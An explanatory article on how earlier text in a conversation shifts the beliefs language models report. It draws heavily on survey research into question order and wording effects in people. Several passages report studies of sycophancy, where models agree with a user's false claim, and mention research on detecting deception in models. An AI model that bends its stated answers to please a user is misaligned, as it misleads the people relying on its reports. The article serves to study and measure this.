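# How preceding context changes the beliefs a language model reports

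## What does it mean to elicit a belief from a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing and then tune it to hold conversations, so people can ask it questions. Many of these questions concern what is true or right, such as whether a drug treats a disease, whether a tax is fair, or which city is the capital of Australia. Eliciting a belief from a model means asking it a question of this kind and taking its reply, or something else measurable about the model, as evidence of what the model treats as true.

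A language model often answers the same question differently after a long argument, a newspaper article or a few worked examples. Survey researchers encountered this problem in people long before chatbots existed. It is easier to study in a model, because the experimenter has the complete text that preceded an answer and can change one sentence of it and run the model again.

### How a chat model produces an answer

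The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for showing non-experts the inside of a model, reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum". Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, that passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings information into each token's vector from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a small neural network then processes each vector separately. The successive states of a token's vector make up its residual stream, and an activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. Course notes from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, credit Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) with introducing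 the residual stream.

The last step turns the final layer's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example "New Orleans is in", after which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

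Information in this process flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so an argument can affect how the model processes a question only if it comes before the question. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the prediction depends entirely on the last token's final vector. An earlier remark can therefore influence the next word only by affecting that vector, and researchers can try to trace how it does so.

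The context is all the text that a model has before it when it answers, and the user writes only part of it. A developer usually puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the first message. The context can also include earlier turns, documents and worked examples. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial for users, also lists search results, notes that the model wrote in earlier conversations, and the summary that replaces a conversation when it grows too long. The application sends all of this again with every turn. The current flagship Claude models can take up to a million tokens, about three times the length of *Moby-Dick*. Text that a model generates while reasoning towards an answer is also part of the context, though Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that the system normally drops it from later turns.

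A "new chat" in a consumer product may therefore already contain notes about the user. For measurement, a fresh context means a new conversation that contains only the question and fixed instructions.

This text does not change the model's weights, the numbers set by training, so each new conversation starts from the same state. Some research systems are exceptions, such as *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026), which updates some of the weights during use, but *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) still describes deployed agents as largely static. Text can nonetheless have some of the same effects as training. *Learning without training* (2025) shows that running a model with a context gives the same output as running it without that context on suitably altered weights. The actual weights stay the same, and the effect ends when the context is removed.

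### Context effects

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, write a shift in stated belief as a move from p(y | x, ∅) to p(y | x, c), where x is the question, y an answer and c the accumulated context. A context effect is the difference between the two probabilities:

effect on y = p(y | x, c) − p(y | x, ∅)

Here ∅ stands for the fresh context. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" in 97 of 100 fresh conversations, but in 40 of 100 conversations where the user has first insisted on Sydney. The estimated effect on the probability of "Canberra" is −0.57, and the combined probability of the other answers rises by 0.57.

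One changed reply does not establish an effect, because language models usually sample tokens at random according to their probabilities. Reasoning adds more variation. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason several times about the same case, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The baseline is therefore also a distribution, and estimating it requires repeated sampling.

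*BeliefScope* (2026), which varies evidence and social pressure independently, warns that an average effect near zero over many questions may hide large changes in opposite directions. A large effect is also not necessarily a fault. If c contained a credible report that Australia had moved its capital last week, a model that changed its answer would be better than one that kept its old answer.

### What researchers measure

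The simplest way to measure a belief is to ask the model to choose between two statements, give a rating from 0 to 100, or state a probability. This measures the model's response to one wording in one format.

Behaviour is a second source of evidence. Geng and colleagues give the model a task in which each available tool or action implies a position, much as choosing a vegan restaurant implies a view of veganism. They infer the model's stance from its choice, but the inference can fail if the task gives the model another reason to make that choice.

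Some methods examine a model's activations instead of its reply. A truth probe is a simple classifier that uses these activations to separate true statements from false ones. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) built one in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* by giving a model yes/no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", with each of the two answers attached. They recorded the residual stream at the answer token and fitted a logistic regression to tell factual pairs from non-factual ones. The truth direction is the line along which such a classifier separates the two. The logit lens, which needs no extra training, applies the model's last step to an intermediate layer as if it were the final one and lists the highest-ranked tokens. Both methods detect information in an activation, but they do not show whether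 the model uses it. Lincroft and colleagues caution that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first halfway through the model.

Interventions test whether a model uses the information in its internal states. In activation patching, an experimenter runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", saves one activation, and inserts it at the matching place while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation was enough to cause the shift. Activation steering, which *MURANO* (2026) includes in its toolkit for such experiments, instead shifts activations in a chosen direction. Both methods change an internal state while keeping the text fixed, so the experimenter can observe the effect on the output.

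### Three readings of a changed answer

Suppose a model correctly says in a fresh context that Canberra is Australia's capital. In another conversation it gives the same answer, but the user objects that the capital is Sydney, and the model agrees with the user. At least three things could explain the change.

When a model answers "Sydney" to a question about Australia's capital, the preceding context may have changed its interpretation of the question, its belief, or only its report. The interpretation changes if the model takes "capital" to mean "leading commercial city" in a conversation about business, or takes the question to be about a fictional Australia in a conversation about an alternate-history novel. The belief changes if the model now treats Sydney as the capital, so that every way of measuring the belief gives Sydney. Only the report changes if the model still treats Canberra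 as the capital but answers "Sydney" to go along with the user. Survey researchers divide the process of answering a question into four stages, from comprehension to the final response, and would place these changes at different stages.

The readings make different predictions about what the model will do next, with the conversation still in place.

| | Rephrased question: "Leaving aside stories and commerce, which city is officially Australia's capital today?" | Different audience: the original question, with only an independent grader to read the reply | Downstream task: book a flight for a delegate with a meeting in the official capital |
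|---|---|---|---|
| Change of interpretation | Canberra | Sydney | Canberra |
| Change of belief | Sydney | Sydney | Sydney |
| Change of report | Sydney, while the same user is reading | Canberra | Canberra, if the booking does not reopen the dispute |

The tests have to continue the same conversation because, under all three readings, the model would go back to answering "Canberra" in a new one. Each test also needs its own copy of the conversation, since a follow-up question becomes context for whatever comes after it. This is easy with fixed weights because the experimenter can copy the text up to the moment of agreement and add a different ending to each copy, which is impossible with a survey respondent.

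The tests are less clear-cut in practice than in the table. For example, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, used the audience test to study sycophancy, which is agreement with a user's claim that the model would otherwise reject. They told four frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic in some prompts that the user would see the answer, and in others that only a private grader would. Every prompt stated that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false claim pulled answers towards the wrong option by similar amounts in both conditions, and the researchers checked that the models understood the audience instruction and could act on it. This is evidence against the idea that the models change their reports depending on who is reading. It is weaker evidence against a trained habit of agreeing with the user regardless of who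 is reading.

Agents can also give a false answer in private more often than they endorse it in public, which is less expected. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) put ten agents, all running on the same model, in a chatroom to discuss a factual question, and had three of them argue for a false answer. After each round, the experimenters questioned the other seven privately and separately. On turns after they had met the false claim, these agents gave the false answer in private 51.6% of the time but endorsed it in the chat only 19.7% of the time. Social psychologists distinguish public compliance, which is agreement without a private change of mind, from private acceptance, and here acceptance was more common than compliance. The agents' interpretation of the question could also have produced these figures, because the private prompt asked for an answer based on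 the agent's knowledge and the discussion, and an agent might have reported what the group seemed to think. Huang and colleagues therefore also asked agents for their own view, and the false answers persisted.

Researchers who look for lies in models face the same ambiguity. They often establish a model's belief in one context, assume the model still holds it in another, and label a contradictory answer there as deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a case where that assumption looks wrong. A system prompt told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and the researchers found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the role. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed what Gemini treated as true about itself, though they allowed that it might have been following instructions. Similarly, the first answer in the Canberra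 case doesn't prove that the model still believes that answer when it gives the second.

### "Belief" as a working term

All of this uses "belief" operationally, for whatever makes a model's answers and choices hang together. Smolin and Wilder give the idea a mathematical form. They suppose that a model's responses about some uncertain event all reflect one hidden number z between 0 and 1, the degree of belief that the event is true. For a yes-or-no decision j, they fit

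logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

where aⱼ = 1 means that the model takes the action and the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. As z rises, the action becomes more likely, and α and β let each prompt have its own threshold and sharpness. The researchers then inferred z from some of a model's responses and predicted the rest. They used 16 prompts per case, on screening patients for kidney disease, on finding the werewolf in a party game and on forecasting social science experiments. For highly capable models the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other responses together. That is a fair reason to begin with stated answers in a strong model. In weaker models the responses cohered much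 less, and the threshold for acting often rose when the prompt described the decision as a bet.

Other researchers define a model's beliefs by its internal activations. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) count a statement as a belief if a probe classes its activations as true, as a disbelief if the probe classes them as false, and as a suspended belief if it classes them as neither. They then calculate how often a belief survives when it is paired with other statements the model does not reject. In the median model, beliefs about where cities are survived in 88% of these pairings, compared with 71% for medical indications and 74% for word definitions.

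Some critics reject the word "belief" because, they argue, a language model only predicts the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them reproduce. A model might likewise track truth in order to predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein treat whether any actual model does so as an empirical question, and they propose criteria that an internal representation should meet before anyone calls it belief-like.

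Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask how a model can have beliefs, which seem to need stability, when its outputs appear unstable. One response is that a model has no settled beliefs apart from a context, and that beliefs belong to an instance, meaning the weights together with a particular text, or to a persona that the text calls up. Huang and colleagues adopt a version of this view for their experiment, where "an agent's state is its context". Smolin and Wilder's evidence partly supports it. Responses that shared the same reasoning generally predicted each other better than responses that followed different reasoning, but the latter usually still helped to predict each other, which suggests that the weights contribute something common across contexts.

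If beliefs belong to instances, the answer "Canberra" in a fresh context is no more the model's real belief than an answer it gives in any other context. A fresh context is still a useful baseline because anyone can reproduce it.

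## How do earlier questions and framing change people's answers?

Survey researchers can't erase a respondent's memory of a question, so asking the same person again in a different order would measure memory as well as order. Instead, they run split-ballot experiments, in which random halves of a sample get different wordings or question orders. Chance decides who gets which version, so a difference larger than sampling error must come from the questionnaire. In *Forbid Or Allow?*, an article for CBS News, where she directed surveys, Frankovic lists several ways to make the split. An interviewer can alternate between versions or flip a coin, and a telephone pollster can go by whether the last digit of the number is odd or even. The method measures how much the group's answers shift, but it can't identify which people would have answered differently.

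### One word in the question

In 1941 Donald Rugg published an experiment that became the model for many later ones. Half of an American sample heard the question "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" The other half heard "forbid" in place of "allow". Logically, answering no to the first question is the same as answering yes to the second. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues) reports that 62% said no to "allow" but only 46% said yes to "forbid". Frankovic gives 75% and 54% for the same experiment, probably because her figures leave out people with no opinion. By either count, many Americans would neither allow such speeches nor forbid them. One explanation is that "forbid" is a harsh word, while "allow" can suggest approval. Another is that people without a strong opinion say no to either question.

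Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in 36 samples with 6,344 participants, and the effect held up across ten countries and seven languages. It does not hold for every topic. In 1989 the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, found that 32% would not allow marriages between black and white people, while 19% would forbid them. In the same year's survey, the figures for a speech by an "admitted communist" were nearly the same, with 35% who would not allow it and 34% who would forbid it. An experiment from Indiana University (2023) found a similar asymmetry, with more people saying that abortion should be legal in health-related circumstances than saying that it should not be illegal.

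Adding a word to a question can also bring a value to mind. In 1974 Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans whether someone who wanted to make a speech against churches and religion should be allowed to speak, and 65.8% said yes. In another version, which asked whether the person should be allowed "the freedom to speak", 71.7% said yes. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of Replication or Generalization?*, repeated the experiment in the United States and ten other countries. They found the effect in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six. They attribute the pattern to how much each national culture emphasises freedom. If they are right, the word adds no information about the speech but reminds people of a value they already hold, so it has no effect on people who care less about freedom.

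### Question order

An earlier question can change people's answers more than rewording the question does. The table gives the percentage of Americans who chose a particular answer when the question came first and when it came second. *The Context Paradox in Attitude Surveys* (Strack, Martin and Schwarz, 1987) reports the happiness figures, and *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) reports the others.

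| Question and answer | The other question | Came first | Came second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal abortion for a married woman who wants no more children: yes (1979) | Legal abortion after a likely birth defect | 60.7% | 48.1% |
| Legal abortion after a likely birth defect: yes (1979) | Legal abortion for a married woman who wants no more children | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| Admit Communist reporters to the United States: yes (1948) | Should a Communist country admit American reporters? | 37% | 73% |
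| Businesses may spend money on elections: yes (1947) | The same question about unions | 13.3% | 23.6% |
| Unions may spend money on elections: yes (1947) | The same question about businesses | 23.2% | 16.3% |
| Happiness with life in general: very happy (1979) | Happiness with marriage | 52.4% | 38.1% |

Survey researchers call it carryover when an earlier question moves a later answer towards itself, and backfire when it moves the answer away. The table includes examples of both.

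Schuman and Presser asked people whether abortion should be legally available to a married woman who "does not want any more children", and whether it should be available when there is "a strong chance of serious defect in the baby". Most people say yes to the birth-defect question, and when it comes first, fewer say yes to the question about the married woman. Answers to the birth-defect question are the same in either order. Researchers have proposed two explanations. After the question about birth defects, people may assume the married woman has other reasons (subtraction), or not wanting a child may seem a weak reason compared with a strong one (contrast).

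Both explanations require people to find a birth defect the more compelling reason, and Stark and colleagues tested this with 14 samples from 12 countries between 2013 and 2015. Support for abortion for the married woman fell in every country except Japan. It fell by about 21 percentage points in two German samples and by 10.2 and 5.5 points in two American ones, though the 5.5-point drop was not quite significant. But it also fell in Denmark, Norway (from 85.9% to 75.2%) and Sweden, where people found the two reasons about equally acceptable when each was asked about first. Neither explanation accounts for those drops. In an older study, nobody mentioned birth defects when asked why they favoured or opposed abortion for the married woman, which is also evidence against subtraction.

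The question about reporters is the most dramatic case of carryover. It asks whether the United States should "let Communist newspaper reporters from other countries come in here" and send home the news as they see it. A companion question asks the same about American reporters in "a Communist country like Russia". People who have just said that Russia should admit American reporters can hardly refuse Russian ones without seeming unfair. Schuman and Presser called this a norm of evenhandedness. When they repeated the experiment in 1980, the effect was considerably smaller. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, report that in the later experiment roughly half of respondents would admit Communist reporters when that question came first, and nearly three quarters when it came second.

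Klein and colleagues repeated the question with North Korea, or another suitable country, as the adversary. According to Silber and colleagues, the effect was significant in only 36% of the samples, but it was clear when all the samples were combined, and results varied between samples no more than expected by chance. The low share of significant results is weak evidence against the effect, because the project required only 80 participants per site and many sites had about 100, too few to detect a moderate effect reliably.

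The questions about campaign money are a stronger test of the fairness explanation, because a norm of evenhandedness can change an answer only if people favour one side to begin with. In four of Stark and colleagues' 11 samples, people rated unions and businesses about equally, and question order had no effect. In the other seven, people preferred one side, and all but the Icelandic sample showed the predicted shift. The evidence for evenhandedness here is much stronger than the evidence for subtraction or contrast in the abortion items.

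The effect of question order on reported happiness is harder to predict. Schuman and Presser found that fewer people called themselves very happy after a question about their marriage, even though well over 60% had called the marriage very happy. Another survey found the opposite. Strack and colleagues thought the direction depended on whether people took the two questions as belonging together. They tested this by asking 180 students at the University of Illinois to rate their happiness with dating and with life in general. When the general question came first, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.16. When the dating question came first, at the bottom of the page before the general question, it was 0.55. In a third version, a sentence introduced the two questions together as being about two areas of life, and the correlation was only 0.26. Students in that group apparently left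 dating out of their general answer because they had just reported on it.

The average ratings didn't change significantly in any condition, but who said they were happy did. This is a human example of the warning in *BeliefScope* that an average can hide movement in opposite directions. The drop from 0.55 to 0.26 is also only just significant, on a one-sided test. *Priming and communication*, the 1988 article, reports on 360 undergraduates and reaches the same conclusion. The best-known version of the finding is more extreme and uses a question about how many dates the student had last month. As quoted in Bet On It's *Grist for Arnold's Mill*, the correlation between dating and general happiness rose from near zero to 0.66 when the dating question came first. Surveys outside this setting show weaker effects. Replication Index, a blog critical of this literature, cites a 2005 meta-analysis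 by Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi, which found that earlier items had only a small and inconsistent effect on reported well-being. A deliberately chosen pair of questions can therefore substantially change which students say they are happy, but this is poor evidence that an ordinary questionnaire does so.

### Four places where an earlier question can act

Tourangeau and Rasinski divide answering into four stages. A respondent interprets the question, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings, turns them into a judgment, and reports an answer. Earlier items can affect every stage and produce either carryover or backfire at each, which partly explains why the direction of an effect is so hard to predict.

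They demonstrated the effect on interpretation with the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure bill before Congress. After a block of questions about inflation, 27.5% of respondents favoured the bill, compared with 12.5% after neutral questions and 8.8% when the same inflation questions were scattered through the questionnaire. The block also reduced "don't know" answers from 62.5% to 55.0%. Of those who gave an opinion, 61% were in favour after the block and 33% after neutral questions. People seem to have inferred from the block that the bill was a measure against inflation. The researchers then repeated the experiment with another unfamiliar issue, and the effect disappeared when the question explained the issue.

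Backfire at this stage comes from the ordinary norms of conversation. Strack and colleagues give the example of someone who asks "How is your wife?" and then "And how is your family?" The second question seems to be about the children. In the same way, after a question about marriage, people can take a general question about happiness to mean happiness apart from marriage. But if many specific questions come first, people may take the general one as a request to sum up, which Tourangeau and Rasinski suggest as a reason the marriage effect doesn't always replicate. The answer scale is part of the context too. *The Construction of Attitudes* (Schwarz and Bohner, 2001) describes an experiment in which people rated politicians on an 11-point scale whose bottom end was labeled "don't think highly of him". When the scale ran from 0 to 10, people took this label to mean an absence of good thoughts.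 When it ran from −5 to +5, they took it to mean bad thoughts and rated every politician higher.

At the retrieval stage, earlier questions can change which of their beliefs people recall without changing how they understand the question. Tourangeau and Rasinski found more support for legal abortion among people who had first answered four questions on women's rights than among those who had answered four on traditional values. Support in a neutral group fell in between. The earlier questions probably did not change how people interpreted the abortion question, because the issue is familiar and the question was plain. Tourangeau and Rasinski expected the effect only in people with mixed views, because committed supporters already think of women's rights and committed opponents have no supporting beliefs to recall.

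People can also notice what the context has brought to mind and set it aside. In one study, people in a good mood rated their whole lives as more satisfying, but not when the interviewer had first asked about the weather, which gave them another explanation for the mood. When people overcorrect, their answers move in the opposite direction from the one the context suggests. A block of questions on the government's duty to provide services such as hospitals and roads lowered support for welfare spending, but only when it came immediately before the welfare question.

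The evidence is inconsistent on whether earlier questions have more effect when they are grouped together. In Tourangeau and Rasinski's account, retrieval effects on familiar issues are clearest when the earlier questions are scattered, because people are less likely to notice and discount them. A related telephone study, *Belief accessibility and context effects in attitude measurement*, varied the questions that came before items on abortion, welfare, the Nicaraguan Contras and missile defence. The earlier questions changed answers on three of the four issues, and their effects were especially strong when they were grouped just before the target question and closely resembled it. Whether the earlier questions were grouped therefore doesn't reliably show which stage of answering an effect came from.

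Judgment concerns how a respondent uses what they have recalled. Evenhandedness affects this step because the companion question supplies a rule for deciding. An earlier item can also supply a standard of comparison. Schwarz and Bohner describe a study that used General Colin Powell, who was then widely admired. People who were asked which party he had recently joined afterwards rated the Republican Party more highly. Those asked which party had offered him its presidential candidacy, which he declined, rated it lower, presumably because they now thought of Powell as outside the party and the rest of the party looked worse by comparison. Similarly, recalling happy events from the present raised students' satisfaction with life, while recalling past ones without much detail lowered it.

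In practice, it is often impossible to tell whether context changed what people thought of (retrieval) or how much weight they gave it (judgment). For example, after people watched more television news about energy, their ratings of President Carter's energy policy and of his overall performance were more closely correlated. They may have thought of energy more often when rating his overall performance, given it more weight, or both.

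In the last stage, the respondent fits the judgment to the available answers and may edit it. In one experiment, an extreme example affected later ratings, but the effect disappeared when the researchers labelled every point on the scale, which suggests that the judgments had not changed. Some people edit an answer to agree with an earlier one. Others, after several answers in a row on the same side, give one on the other side so that the interviewer won't think they are extremists.

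### Belief sampling

The retrieval stage has a simple mathematical form. People rarely recall everything they believe about an issue. They recall a sample that over-represents whatever comes to mind most easily, and Tourangeau and Rasinski suggest that they may then average it. If a respondent recalls n considerations, and sᵢ is how far the i-th one favours the proposal, the judgment with equal weights is

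J = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

An earlier question changes the chance of recalling each consideration. If pᵢ is the chance that any one act of recall produces consideration i, the average judgment over many occasions is

E[J] = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₖsₖ

where k is the number of considerations the person holds. Suppose that someone has four thoughts about welfare spending, and that questions about poverty make the first two twice as easy to recall as the others.

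| Consideration | Value | Chance of recall, neutral questions | Chance of recall, after questions on poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children should not go hungry | +3 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Anyone can lose a job | +1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Taxes are already high | −2 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Some recipients could work | −2 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Average judgment | | 0 | +0.67 |

If this person recalls two thoughts independently, possibly the same one twice, and says yes when their average value is positive, the chance of a yes rises from 50% to 67%. The four thoughts and their values stay the same. The example also reproduces the prediction about mixed views. If the two −2s were +2s, the average judgment would be +2 in both conditions and the answer would always be yes.

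In the model, after the poverty questions, the more times the person recalls a thought, the closer the average gets to +0.67 and the more reliably they say yes. The average returns to 0 only if they go through all four thoughts and count each once. Tourangeau and Rasinski therefore expect that some extra thought can enlarge a context effect, while exhaustive thought should remove it.

### Stored or constructed?

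In the example, the person has stored the four thoughts but not the judgment. Social psychologists have long disagreed about which of these to call the person's attitude. On the traditional view, people have attitudes and retrieve them when asked, so context effects are measurement error. Schwarz (2007), in *Attitude Construction*, argues that people form evaluations when they need them, from whatever information is accessible at the time. Belief sampling lies between these views, since it holds that people have a fairly stable set of beliefs but give answers that vary with which beliefs they draw on.

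People often give the same answer when asked twice, which is the obvious objection to Schwarz. Replication Index raises it about life satisfaction, where answers a month apart correlate highly. Schwarz replies that some information comes to mind in almost any context. Schwarz and Bohner call this information chronically accessible. A person who constructs a judgment twice from much the same information will get much the same result. The result will also be similar if the information differs but supports the same judgment.

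Schwarz's best evidence concerns strong attitudes. If people simply retrieved their attitudes, strong ones should resist both persuasion and the effects of question order. They do resist persuasion, but a 1992 review by Jon Krosnick and Robert Abelson concluded that the evidence had "clearly" disconfirmed the idea that context effects are greater for weak attitudes. This also counts against Tourangeau and Rasinski's expectation that experts and deeply involved people would be less affected. Schwarz's explanation is that people scrutinise an argument because they notice somebody trying to change their mind, whereas a thought prompted by an earlier question seems to be their own.

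Question order can change the percentages giving each answer while mostly preserving the differences between countries. When Stark and colleagues compared countries by their average answers, the two orders gave nearly the same ranking, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.99 for the four questions. This fits both the view that people retrieve stored attitudes and the view that they form them when asked, since Germans and Norwegians presumably differ both in what they have stored and in what comes readily to mind. Schwarz says that no critical experiment can decide between the views and that the choice depends on which theory explains more with fewer assumptions. Schwarz and Bohner point out that interpretation effects in particular can't settle the question, because people who understand a question differently are answering different questions.

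### Telling a lasting change from a momentary one

Some changes in people's answers persist when they are asked again later without the earlier questions. In a 1975 study, Milton Rokeach confronted people with discrepancies among their own values and found long-term changes in their attitudes and behaviour. This was a stronger treatment than reordering a questionnaire, but Schwarz cites a 1993 study in which answering a single question affected later purchases of expensive goods. Tourangeau and Rasinski suggest that people tend to recall and reuse judgments they have already made, so an answer influenced by question order can become their lasting opinion.

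Other changes disappear once the reason for them is gone. People who expect to hear a persuasive message sometimes shift towards it in advance, apparently to avoid looking gullible. When the experimenter cancels the message, they return to their original position, so the shift seems to have been in what they reported rather than in what they believed.

Private answering gives less certain evidence. If people adjust their answers for an interviewer, the effects should be smaller when they fill in a questionnaire alone, and some are. George Bishop and Hans-Jürgen Hippler found this in 1986 and attributed it to the slower pace, which leaves more time for thought. Because filling in a questionnaire alone both removes the interviewer and slows the pace, it is unclear which change made the effects smaller.

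Psychologists later hoped to prevent editing by using fast, indirect tests. In these tests, researchers infer people's evaluations from reaction times, so people have little opportunity to manage the impression they make. Schwarz reviews evidence that context affects the results of these tests too, usually in the same direction as it affects ordinary answers. In one study, photographs of the same black faces produced more negative automatic responses when the background was an urban street than when it was a church. So editing can't explain all context effects, though it may still explain a particular one.

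Researchers were looking for the effects described above. Frankovic notes that double-digit differences are the exception, and that CBS News and *The New York Times* recently found none when they tested variants of candidates' names, such as "Rudy" and "Rudolph" Giuliani. A 1985 review by Schuman and Graham Kalton, quoted by Strack and colleagues, found order effects less common than one might expect. Together, the studies suggest that these effects are most likely when the issue is unfamiliar, when a general question follows a specific one on the same subject, or when two questions invite a comparison between rivals.

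### From respondents to models

The stages correspond fairly well to the three readings of a changed answer. Effects at the interpretation stage, as with the Monetary Control Bill, are changes of interpretation, and effects on how people fit an answer to a scale or edit it for an audience are changes of report. Retrieval and judgment, which come between these stages, match less closely. The welfare respondent who moved from 0 to +0.67 reached a different conclusion, so different measures taken at that moment should agree, and by that standard the belief changed. But the respondent's store of considerations stayed the same, and the new conclusion might not have lasted the day.

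Language models differ from survey respondents in ways that weaken the comparison. A respondent remembers an interview and may reuse judgments from it a month later, whereas a conversation can affect a model's answers in later ones only if some of the text is kept or used in training. Respondents also get tired, which a model with fixed weights does not. Tourangeau and two colleagues found that respondents reported fewer dental visits as an interview went on, and some may have learned that answering yes leads to more questions. A long context might still affect a model's answers through its length alone, which researchers can test by adding neutral filler.

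People remember the gist of what they have heard but forget the wording, while a model still has every earlier question word for word in its context. Scattering related items through a questionnaire makes them less obvious to a person, but we have no particular reason to expect the same of a model.

Running one model repeatedly with both question orders measures the order effect on a single question without comparing groups. It also makes it easy to check models against regularities in human data, such as the QQ equality, which fits the order effect in a well-known poll about Bill Clinton and Al Gore. But repeated runs of one model are not equivalent to a sample of respondents. When 48.1% of Americans accept the married woman's reason, the split mostly reflects differences of opinion between people. A model that says yes in 48.1% of runs has produced both answers from the same weights, so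 the split reflects the model's uncertainty or the randomness of its sampling.

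## Do language models show the order effects that people show?

An experimenter can change how a multiple-choice question is presented without rewording it. For example, a question about a new tax with the options "A. Favour" and "B. Oppose" can come before or after another question, list "Oppose" first, or number its options instead of lettering them. Papers on language models often call all of these order effects, but only question order corresponds to the human experiments on abortion, Communist reporters and happiness. Option order and labels are part of the answer format, and models are so sensitive to them that these features can distort a measurement of question order.

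### Option order and labels

The first large studies found that a label could matter more than the answer attached to it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly government survey, to 43 models and recorded the probability of each option letter. They then shuffled the answers while keeping the letters in alphabetical order, and calculated

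A-bias = P(A) − 1/k

where P(A) is the average probability of the letter A over all the shuffles and k is the number of options. A model whose choice depended only on what the options meant would score 0. Every model had a substantial bias, and it was especially strong in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. The bias remained when the researchers also moved the letter A to other places in the list, so it was not just a preference for whatever came at the top.

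Averaging over all the shuffles cancels this bias. In base models, which have not been tuned to act as assistants, the averages were close to an even split on every question. A model that ignored the content of the answers would produce the same split, so the result does not mean the models were undecided. For example, if a model gives the letter A a probability of 80% whatever it stands for, then with two options "male" gets 80% in one order and 20% in the other, which averages to 50%.

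Lindia Tjuatja and colleagues asked at about the same time whether models share the response biases that survey researchers find in people. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, Tjuatja's team found that the models' biases were generally not human-like. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), which repeated psychology experiments on a GPT model, reports a much larger effect of option order than is typical in people. Other questions in the study showed no order effect. In one condition, the model chose a kiss from a movie star in all 520 runs, whichever option came first.

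In a later experiment with many more runs, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, gave nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of values. They wrote each question in 12 versions and ran every version 25 times, for 18,600 interviews per model. One version reversed the answer scale. All nine models favoured whichever option came last, and Llama-3.1-8B chose one answer more than 20 times as often when that answer moved from the top of the list to the bottom. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, reports that the 2026 version of this study covers 18 models and 334,800 interviews, and that almost all the models had this recency bias.

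People have a recency bias too when an interviewer reads the options aloud, but they tend to favour early options when they read the list themselves. The models resemble listeners, although they receive written text. This comparison is uncertain because reversing the options changed their labels as well as their positions. "Very important" moved from option 1 at the top to option 5 at the bottom, so the models might have favoured the last position or the highest number. This ambiguity also makes it hard to compare the result with the older preference for the letter A.

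Larger models changed their answers less. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini-1.5-Pro often reproduced their original answers exactly for more than half of the questions after a change, while Llama-3.2-1B did so for fewer than 5% on average. This difference may partly reflect how much each model's answers vary from run to run. A model that gives the same answer every time is more likely to match its original answers exactly over 25 runs, and Rupprecht and colleagues found that the smaller models varied more even when the question stayed the same.

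In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave people and models the same text-classification tasks with various changes to the instructions. Changing the set of labels affected both people and models, but reversing the order of the labels changed people's judgments less than the models'.

### Question order

Question order can affect a model's answer only if the earlier question and its answer stay in the context. *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models a 120-item personality test, either with each item in a fresh context or with all of them in one conversation. Using one conversation generally made the answers more consistent. When the researchers reworded the answer options, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave an item the same score in all three runs 12% of the time in fresh contexts and 70% of the time in a conversation. They attribute this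 to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its context, here its own earlier answers.

Those earlier answers also moved the models' personality scores away from those in fresh contexts, most of all in GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo, so the added consistency is poor evidence of a stable personality. Reordering the items had little effect on the GPT models but a considerable effect on Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B.

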